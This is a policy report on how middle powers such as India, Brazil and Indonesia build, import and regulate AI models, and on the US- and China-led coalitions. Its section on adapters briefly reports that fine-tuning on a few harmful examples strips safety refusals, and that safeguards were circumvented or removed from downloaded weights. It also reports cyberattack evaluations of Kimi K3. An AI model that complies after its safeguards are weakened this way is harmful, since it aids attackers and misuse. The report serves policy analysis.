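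Serving users also costs money. If 100 million Indians each used 10,000 tokens a day on a model with 33 billion active parameters, this would take 6.6 × 10^22 operations a day, at two operations per active parameter per token. About 1,900 H100s could do that for $50 million a year if they ran as fast as they do in training. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text, so the actual cost could be several times higher. Sarvam would need many more paying customers to cover it.

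### Does AI that does research help followers?

AI now does some of the work of improving AI, and the leading companies have the best models for it. METR estimated that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

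*My picture of the present in AI* gives a lower estimate, that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the work and experiments still need chips. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute could make Anthropic's progress look faster for a while. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration it found, but it could not publish much of its evidence.

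Countries behind the frontier can use many of the same AI tools as the leaders. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time on a benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it 15 months later. A small team in Bengaluru or Campinas can therefore test a published method much faster than it could two years ago. Some of the best tools are also open. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, which saves money on every experiment.

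Even so, the leaders probably gain more. They use their strongest models before anyone else and have the chips to test the ideas those models produce. A follower that improved half as fast as the frontier, by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of 28, would fall another six months behind every year. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show a change that large yet. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier rose only from three months to four. AI research tools may help South Korea keep pace, because it has engineers and will soon have more chips, but the tools can't replace the chips and experienced staff that Brazil and Indonesia lack.

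### Carnegie's four scenarios

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) builds four scenarios by varying the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium, which is the advantage of the best models over open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

Fast progress and a large premium produce Chokepoint World, in which the best models depend on huge amounts of compute, laboratories stop rivals from distilling them, and the US government restricts access to the most powerful ones. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that some middle powers should seek a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. None of the three countries makes a component as important as South Korea's memory chips. India's best protection is the size of its market, but that would protect it less if American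 security agencies objected to a sale. Brazil could offer sites and clean power. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends hosting secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, although Brazil would still need American licences for many of the chips. Indonesia would have the least to offer.

The article names the other three scenarios Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Judging by the names, Tiered Access combines slow progress with a large premium. Countries would compete for a place in Washington's upper tier. Membership of Pax Silica would help India, Brazil's partnership with Huawei would hurt its chances, and the November chip rule suggests that Indonesia would start in a lower tier. But slow progress would also give domestic developers time, and if frontier spending stopped growing, India could keep paying the same $83 million or less for each new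 run.

In Transform or Die, progress is presumably fast and the premium small. Anyone could download a model nearly as good as the best within months, so a country's success would depend on how quickly its companies changed the way they work. In theory, Brazil's plan suits this scenario because most of its money goes to businesses. Indonesia could repeat its low-cost adaptations with each new base model. India would have the most to gain and lose, since its outsourcing companies sell the kind of software work these models do.

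Adopt for Advantage, with slow progress and a small premium, would be the easiest scenario for all three countries. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. If frontier progress also slowed, a clinic in Java or a court in Recife could use a cheap local model for years, and good regional text would be worth more than a larger computing cluster.

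Progress is currently fast. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and the past year's rise was well above even that newer trend. The premium on frontier models depends on the task. It is small for routine office work, which points to Transform or Die. It is much larger for the hardest cyber security work, and June's cut-off looked like an early version of Chokepoint World. Winter-Levy and colleagues warn that the speed of progress and the premium are linked, because progress that depends on huge amounts of compute could be fast and also widen the leaders' advantage.

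### Forecasts to the end of 2028

Most published forecasts of how followers will do concern China. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached a level the frontier had passed four to five months earlier. It also projected when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026. The overall Chinese trend pointed to March 2027, 11 months after the release, and Moonshot's faster trend pointed to late December 2026. These projected lags are longer than Kimi K3's four to five months because Mythos Preview was well ahead of Kimi K3 and Anthropic's scores were rising faster than Moonshot's. Moonshot may have beaten the forecast, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind public closed models on another index in early December.

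A middle power will probably do worse than China, which has more chips and more developers. The probabilities below are the author's judgement. "Within a year" means no more than 12 months behind the best public model on a broad index such as Epoch AI's.

| | Releases a model trained from scratch that is within a year, in 2027–28 | Has one still within a year on 31 December 2028 | Has an adapted foreign model within a year on that date |
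| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 90% | 65% | 85% |
| UAE | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| India | 35% | 15% | 60% |
| Brazil | 5% | 2% | 45% |
| Indonesia | 3% | 1% | 40% |

The 65% forecast for South Korea assumes that parliament funds the frontier project and that most of its 10,000 chips go to one developer. If the ministry divides the chips between several teams, the forecast should fall to about 45%. The 50% forecast for the Emirates depends on American licences and on MBZUAI releasing a much better successor to K2 Horizon. If Washington suspended the licences for more than a few months, the forecast should be closer to 25%.

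India's chances depend mostly on Sarvam's trillion-parameter model. If it comes out in February 2027, it will need about 155 points on Epoch AI's index to count as frontier-adjacent, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from a year earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 after a training run about as large as Sarvam could manage. A year of better methods might make up the seven points, but Sarvam's weakness in software engineering makes that less likely than not. Each month of delay raises the target by a point or more. If the model reaches the target, the chance that India still has a frontier-adjacent model at the end of 2028 would rise from 15% to perhaps 35%, and it would rise further if the mission gave one developer 10,000 linked chips.

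Brazil is unlikely to train a frontier-adjacent model from scratch (a 5% chance) because its supercomputer may not arrive before the end of 2028. Buying Chinese chips may not be quicker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Brazil's chance should rise to about 15% if the government gives one team $50 million or more in 2027 to rent chips and hire people who have trained large models. A similar grant from Danantara, Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund, would help less because Indonesia has even fewer people with that experience.

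The last column depends on foreign developers continuing to publish the weights of good models. If American, Chinese and European companies all stopped in 2027, almost every adapted model would be more than a year behind by the end of 2028. The column also depends on developers choosing recent base models, as AI Singapore does, because a new Sahabat-AI built on a two-year-old Llama would fail.

The chances of every country in the table depend on how fast the leaders improve. If the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by more than 25 points in 2027, compared with about 21 over the past year, the probabilities in the first two columns should fall by about a third. They would rise if the leading laboratories slowed down together, for example under the common capability limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November (discussed by Kaplan).

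## How building or importing models affects safety rules

India, Brazil and Indonesia will probably still rely mostly on foreign or adapted models at the end of 2028. Developers abroad will therefore make many of the decisions that determine how safe those models are, and the three governments can influence those decisions only through rules.

People disagree about how well countries that import AI models can regulate them. Some argue that importers regulate more freely because they have no developer of their own to protect. Others argue that importers' rules achieve little because, for example, a ministry in Jakarta can't tax or inspect a company in San Francisco. In their view, only countries that build models have the experts to test them and the standing to set international standards.

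### Twenty jurisdictions compared

The best evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers 19 middle powers and the European Union. It identifies 101 laws, official guidance documents, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 that define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or have provisions aimed at risks specific to such models, such as help with making biological weapons.

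They then recorded every provision in four areas: assessing risks to a whole sector or society, evaluating models, banning uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing in an area, they recorded that too. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas (the paper's conclusion says fifteen), but ten have no binding provision. The abstract slightly overstates the case when it says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, because the paper counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a duty.

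| | Binding provisions | Whom they mainly bind | Own model near the frontier in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | 26 | Model developers and companies that use AI | Yes, Mistral's |
| Brazil | 18 | Courts, election campaigns and criminals | No |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Online platforms and criminals | No |
| South Korea | 8 | AI companies, including model developers | Yes, Motif's |
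| UAE | 2 | Companies in Dubai's financial free zone | Yes, MBZUAI's |
| India | 1 | Online platforms | No |
| Japan | 0 | Nobody | No |

Indonesia is not in the sample. Its communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics in December 2023, but the circular isn't binding.

India has 20 provisions in nine documents, and none of its incident-reporting rules applies to model developers. Guidance from its cyber security agency adds AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours. The government also plans a national database of AI incidents, without penalties so that companies will be more willing to report.

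Brazil's judicial council requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and can order corrections. The requirement is one of only three reporting rules in the study with both a deadline and a consequence. The other two are European. But Brazil's rule binds the courts, not the companies whose models they use.

Neither view fits these results well. The EU and South Korea, the two places with binding rules for model developers, also build good models, as the second view predicts. But the United Arab Emirates builds models about as good as South Korea's, and its rules bind almost nobody. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before Mistral existed, so the EU's confidence to regulate probably comes more from the size of its market than from its developers.

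The first view fits draft legislation better. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have written the only bills outside the EU that would require developers to assess risks, evaluate models and report incidents. None of the four has a leading developer. Schwab and colleagues suggest that regulatory ambition may fall as a country's AI industry grows, but say their data aren't enough to tell.

However, none of the four bills has passed. An expert on Chile told the researchers that academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the Chilean bill at public hearings. As in Brazil, a strict law can meet strong opposition even when the country has no developer to protect.

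The counts measure how much governments have written, so a country with many weak provisions can outscore one with a few strong ones. The four areas also come partly from the AI Act, which helps the EU's coverage look complete.

### What an importer can enforce

A government has power over its own suppliers, banks and hospitals even if it has none over a foreign developer. The study records no binding rules in Japan, but Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before a system goes into use and again after a major model update. A developer that wants to sell to the Japanese government therefore has to provide the evidence for those checks.

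The Emirati central bank takes a similar approach. In its guidance, it tells banks to have outside experts review the cyber security of their AI suppliers every year. The guidance isn't law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In India, a central bank committee has recommended testing and independent audits of AI in finance, which could work the same way if the central bank adopted the recommendations.

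These rules apply only to companies that a regulator already supervises, and their reporting triggers have not changed. If a model fails without causing a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment, a bank may not have to report the failure, however serious it is.

### What the builders signed and published

If building models made a country better at AI safety, its developers should be among the more careful ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit in early 2025, explaining how they would measure severe risks and which they would not accept. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

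The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only developers of the most advanced models need the last chapter. Kroet (2025) reported that Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were among the first 26 signatories, and that Meta had refused to sign.

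The table combines the Seoul list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as of December 2025, and the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as of September 2026.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohere (Canada) | Signed | Published | Signed |
| Mistral (France) | Signed | Not published | Signed |
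| Naver (South Korea) | Signed | Published | Not listed |
| Samsung (South Korea) | Signed | Only for AI on devices | Not listed |
| G42 (UAE) | Signed | Published | Not listed |
| TII (UAE) | Signed | Not published | Not listed |
| LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif (South Korea) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| MBZUAI (UAE) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Sarvam (India) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

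Motif, MBZUAI and Mistral, which developed the three best middle-power models, have the weakest records on safety commitments. Motif and MBZUAI appear on none of the lists. Mistral signed both documents, but by December 2025, about ten months after the deadline, it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Mistral last of nine developers, behind China's DeepSeek, and gave it an F for its safety framework. The institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI, and its index can miss work that a company keeps private. For example, Mistral could have sent a framework to the EU's AI Office without publishing it. Still, the index judged the American and Chinese companies the same way, and they all scored higher.

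Publishing a framework doesn't prove much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them, probably the same twelve that METR lists, which include those of Cohere, Naver and G42. It found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that adopted every good practice found in the twelve would score 54%.

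Smaller developers may have no staff to spare for safety testing. Motif had fewer than 30 employees when it joined the Korean contest, and a full testing programme could have occupied several of them. That is a reason for the government to pay for the testing, since it already pays for the chips.

### Did national champions weaken the rules?

France is the usual example of a government that protected its own developer. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for large general-purpose models instead of binding rules. Critics said France was acting on behalf of Mistral, a French AI company whose advisers included a former French digital minister.

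The accusation is plausible, but the three governments did not get what they asked for. The final law sets binding duties for general-purpose models, with the heaviest for those that carry systemic risk. Mistral may have helped lighten those duties, though Germany and Italy had their own reasons for wanting them lighter. The company still wants less delay from regulation, and in a policy paper it calls for "fast-track mechanisms for talent, capital, and compliance".

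South Korea may be a better example. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Its strictest safety duties apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that very few models will ever qualify. It also criticises the science ministry for choosing not to expand the list of high-risk uses when writing the detailed rules.

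The threshold came from an American national security memorandum, according to Asia Business Daily, so the ministry may not have chosen it to spare Korean developers. During drafting in 2025, the ministry said that no model in the world met the threshold yet but that it expected some to do so soon. The threshold doesn't favour only Korean developers. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 also fall below it, though the company's strongest models may not.

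The ministry's own frontier project will be a better test of its motives. The planned chips would be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the project could produce the first Korean model subject to the full duties. If the ministry raises the threshold before then, it will seem much more likely to be protecting a national champion.

### Which models the thresholds catch

The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, although the developer can argue that it doesn't. Developers of such models have to test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

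South Korea's threshold covers a model only if it reaches 10^26 FLOP, is at the state of the art and poses a severe risk. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the resulting duties, which include managing risks over the system's whole life and protecting users. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that would require developers to submit their results to the government and manage incidents.

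California's SB 53, the first American state law aimed at developers of frontier models, also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires companies above a revenue threshold to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore be presumed risky in the EU but would not be covered by either of the other laws.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the EU's threshold | Compared with the Korean and Californian thresholds |
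| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarvam 105B | 7.4 × 10^23 | 14 times below | 135 times below |
| A.X K1 | 2 × 10^24 | 5 times below | 50 times below |
| K2 Horizon | About 3 × 10^24 | 3 times below | 33 times below |
| Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model | About 4 × 10^24 | 2.5 times below | 25 times below |
| Motif 3 | Under 10^25 | Just below | Over 10 times below |
| Mistral Large 4 | Up to 1.8 × 10^25 | Possibly above | At least 5 times below |

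Sarvam 105B, A.X K1 and K2 Horizon fall below all three thresholds. Motif 3 probably does too, since its estimate of 10^25 FLOP includes experiments as well as the final training run. Only Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, might exceed the European threshold. It would be odd for France to have designed the rules to suit Mistral, since Mistral is the only middle-power developer likely to face the heaviest duties.

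Compute was a reasonable measure of risk when better models always needed more of it. But Motif 3 was only five to eight months behind the frontier. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then in about 15 months a developer could use less than 10^25 FLOP to match a model that needs 10^26 today, and would fall outside all three laws.

Regulators could test what a model can do instead of counting operations, but few have said what result would count as dangerous. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 24 target a capability, and none of those sets a level at which the ban takes effect.

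### What adapters inherit

Companies that adapt an open model, as GoTo does in Indonesia, mostly stay outside these rules. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. AI Singapore's additional training of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B used less than 0.3% of the original compute. Alibaba would therefore remain responsible for the underlying model in the EU, and it has not signed the code of practice.

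Whoever adapts a base model also gets its dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on a test of writing attacks on software, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model.

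The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a much harder target.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The result doesn't show that American safeguards are better, because the institutes had switched them off to measure what the models could do, and Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's in June. But the developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, and that anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

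Developers who adapt a model can weaken its safeguards by accident. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless instructions weakened its safeguards. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, weakened them more, and the model then complied with many harmful requests it had previously refused. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an older model, but AI Singapore's warning about its own May 2026 release suggests that developers haven't solved the problem.

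A government could require companies to retest a model after fine-tuning it, in the languages their customers use. It doesn't need to build a model to do that. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term cyber risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain models, which any organisation can improve on its own computers. They also cite the release notes for Kimi K3, in which Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions and advises users to set explicit limits.

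Open weights make testing easier. The British and American institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted at the time. Once the weights were public, an Indonesian university with about 20 suitable chips could run any test without asking Moonshot.

### Do European rules spread abroad?

A country that imports models might not need strict rules of its own if EU rules improve those models. Companies around the world changed how they handled personal data after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, and supporters of the EU's AI Act hoped it would have a similar influence.

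Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether AI companies will follow EU rules outside Europe. Christoph argues that AI differs from data protection, where companies had to rebuild their systems to comply with the law and then had no reason to keep a second, weaker version. An AI developer, in Christoph's view, can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra paperwork only to its European customers. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that companies that sign the code will follow it everywhere because a separate model for each market would be too expensive.

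Each argument is right about a different part of the rules. If a European safety test leads Anthropic to retrain Claude, users in Recife get the safer model too, but they gain nothing from a risk report that Anthropic sends only to the AI Office. Importers increasingly download models from companies that haven't signed the code, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Indonesia would therefore benefit more from European rules by renting Claude than by adapting Alibaba's Qwen.

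Other governments have copied the AI Act only in part. Several use its category of high-risk systems, but none in the study has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. South Korea came closest, with its own threshold and definition.

### Testing institutes and the New Delhi summit

Countries that import AI models can gain expertise without building one. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, and Britain's is among the most experienced in the world. Britain is an imperfect example, because Google DeepMind's presence in London gives its institute a large pool of researchers to hire from. The institute has no legal power to demand a model or order changes after a test. Of the eleven bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

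Governments formed a network of these institutes in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in 2026 to work on good practice in testing, according to AISI.

Kenya's membership shows that a country can join without a model near the frontier. Gaining influence is harder, because the members with the most staff and computing power will tend to choose the testing methods. India, Brazil and Indonesia were not founding members, but they could contribute tests in Hindi, Portuguese or Javanese that the richer institutes can't easily make.

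India had more influence as host of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration there that focused on spreading AI's benefits and widening access to computing. It set no limits on dangerous models. Developers also voluntarily committed to share information about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had included a promise not to release a model that was too dangerous.

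This change reflects what many importing countries worry about. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, based partly on a June 2026 workshop, finds that debates about sovereign AI are mostly about dependence on foreign companies and governments, and rarely cover cyberattacks, biological weapons or uncontrolled AI agents. The June cut-off strengthened this tendency, because people abroad paid more attention to Washington's "kill switch" than to what the models could do.

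Stanford FSI suggests that the United States could offer guaranteed access to its best models in return for safety and security commitments. This could give importers a reason to adopt stricter rules, but few governments would trust an American guarantee so soon after June. The offer would work best for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy.

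## Pax Silica, China's rival organisation and the choice of coalition

The United States could make such an offer through Pax Silica, a group it already leads. The State Department launched it in December 2025 for countries that supply or buy what AI depends on, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. So far, its members have made promises about supply chains, not safety. China launched a rival organisation in July 2026, and countries that need technology from both sides now have to decide which to join.

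### What Pax Silica members promise

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and not binding. Signatories say they will tighten investment screening, build trusted data networks and reduce "excessive dependencies". They also recognise the importance of helping each other enforce policies that protect sensitive technologies. In practice, these policies include export controls. The text doesn't mention China, but its passages on unfair trade are obviously aimed at Chinese subsidies and dumping.

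The declaration's most valuable line for an importer is a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology, which only commits members to try. The declaration doesn't guarantee a number of chips, require notice before a cut-off or set a penalty for imposing one. Japan, South Korea, Britain and India had all signed by June 2026, and they lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

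Seven countries signed Pax Silica at the start: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026 and India in February. By October it had 25 signatories, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the group but lists the usual criticisms, including that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing Canada and Mexico.

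The EU signed on 23 June, 11 days after the cut-off. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites secure chip supplies, closer coordination with allies and new business for European companies as the reasons. Critics had warned that membership would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and chip policy. France had more reason than most to share that worry, since Mistral is French and President Macron had just called Washington's behaviour nationalist. Germany and Italy have signed in their own names, but France has not. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe bargains from a weak position because it has no coherent chip policy, even though the whole industry depends on ASML's machines.

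In November, ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the Emirates. The ten will set up five working groups but impose no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

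This looks like the beginning of an inner circle, but joining has not yet given members reliable access to chips. Singapore has signed both declarations, but the American chip rule of 19 November still requires licences for exports there. In November 2025, two months before joining Pax Silica, the Emirates got permission to buy chips for G42 through their own agreement with Washington.

### What China offers

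On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its stated aim is to promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be based in Shanghai and is outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders.

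The state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the agreement at the end of July. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify it, according to Xinhua. The organisation is still being set up, so it is too early to judge it by results.

President Xi Jinping promised to fund 5,000 AI research projects over five years, along with training programmes and cooperation centres. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* reports that the offer covers developing countries in general, including members of the African Union and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. India is in BRICS, so in principle it could benefit without joining WAICO.

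Chinese models are WAICO's other attraction. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* contrasts investment and shared controls from Washington with downloadable models from Beijing. But anyone can download an open-weight model without joining WAICO, and AI Singapore was using Alibaba's before WAICO existed. In July, Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to its best models. Membership would become much more valuable if it did so and exempted members, but it has not promised an exemption.

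### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

State Department officials drafted a letter telling countries to choose between Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to a Reuters report of 14 August in Taipei Times (2026). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", they wrote. The letter was for the 35 signatories of a looser American statement on AI from June, including the members of Pax Silica.

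The draft had no date and mentioned neither China nor WAICO. Officials hadn't sent it by mid-August, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. But an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

Kazakhstan was trying to benefit from belonging to both groups. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June, and three weeks later the government signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told a conference there that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence". As of 22 October, RUSI knew of no other country in both.

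Kazakhstan has a lot to lose if Washington carries out the threat. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first was late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models are adaptations of Meta's Llama. The government also plans a $10 billion data centre complex with 100,000 Nvidia chips and wants 186 megawatts of capacity in use in 2027, which would power about 93,000 chips at two kilowatts each.

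Washington had shown no sign of punishing Kazakhstan by October. On 2 October, seven weeks after the Reuters report, Kazakhstan's main telecoms company and the American developer Firebird signed an initial agreement for a data centre. Such agreements commit the parties to little, though, and the real test will come when Firebird needs export licences to ship the chips. Delaying those licences would hurt Kazakhstan far more than expelling it from Pax Silica, if Washington wants to apply pressure.

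Kazakhstan's large reserves of critical minerals also give it unusual protection. The United States wants these minerals because China dominates their supply and has restricted exports. Washington might be less patient with a country that could offer only customers.

Singapore faced the same choice in September. Its digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that it was considering an invitation to WAICO and that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had no common position on either group. 蕃新聞's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026) quotes a political scientist at the National University of Singapore who thinks membership could give the country more say over AI standards if WAICO proves independent. Other analysts warned of American technology sanctions. Singapore has more American business to lose than Kazakhstan. It also has less to gain, because it already has a national programme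 that can use Chinese models.

### Where India, Brazil and Indonesia stand

| Position in December 2026 | India | Brazil | Indonesia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pax Silica | Member since February | Not a member | Not a member |
| San Francisco Declaration | Signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| WAICO | Not a member | Founding member | Founding member |
| BRICS | Member, chair for 2026 | Member | Member since January 2025 |

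The State Department's threat matters most to India, which would risk its place in Pax Silica by joining WAICO. Brazil and Indonesia aren't members of Pax Silica. Brazil's position could still change, because its Congress normally has to approve treaties of this kind, and the new Congress taking office in February will be further to the right.

BRICS gives all three countries a forum that includes China but not the United States. At the July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders called for the UN to lead the global governance of AI. They could easily agree on this because it did not require any member to accept another's rules. BRICS is unlikely to develop a common AI programme because India and China are rivals.

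The UN has its own scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments together every year. Every UN member can attend the dialogue, so India, Brazil and Indonesia can take part without choosing a side. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

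Neither process can bind a government or a company, and the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed using the dialogue to negotiate a detailed framework instead of another declaration. Under this plan, countries would share a method for evaluating frontier models, link governance to fairer access and make their national rules more compatible. Importers would gain a lot from the shared evaluation method, since few of them can test a frontier model alone. But the plan needs cooperation from American developers, whose government doesn't support the panel.

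### Chips, models or foreign policy?

Dependence on foreign models did not decide which side India, Indonesia and Brazil took. India's best-known AI company sells Chinese models, but India joined the American group. Indonesia and Brazil joined the Chinese group, although Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds mainly on American models and Brazil's Maritaca relies on Google's cloud.

Countries' need for chips explains a little more of their choice of coalition. India wants many more GPUs, so it has a strong interest in good relations with the United States, which licenses their export. Brazil and Indonesia mostly adapt open models, which takes few chips, so they have less to fear from US export restrictions. But Indonesia joined WAICO even though the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat wants a gigawatt of Nvidia computing capacity. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as part of an effort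 to promote American AI technology, and argues that India signed during its own AI summit because the group was always more about AI than about semiconductors.

Foreign policy and trade probably mattered most. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly border clash in 2020, and India signed Pax Silica less than three weeks after President Trump announced a deal to cut tariffs on Indian goods. China is Brazil's largest trading partner, and Trump had put a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods in 2025, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Indonesia has avoided formal alliances since the Cold War, and Chinese companies have invested heavily in its nickel industry.

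A better domestic model would therefore probably not have changed any of the three decisions. The membership lists support this, since Pax Silica includes South Korea and the Emirates, which have two of the best middle-power models, but also Panama and Paraguay, which have no comparable developer.

A large training programme could still draw a country closer to the United States over time, as the need for chips did with the Emirates. If Brazil seriously tried to train a model near the frontier, it would need American export licences more than it does now, unless Huawei could supply enough chips.

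### The case for a group without either superpower

A third option is for middle powers to form their own group. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". The argument fits AI well because both existing groups have a leader that can change the terms at any time, and no member of Pax Silica could stop the June cut-off.

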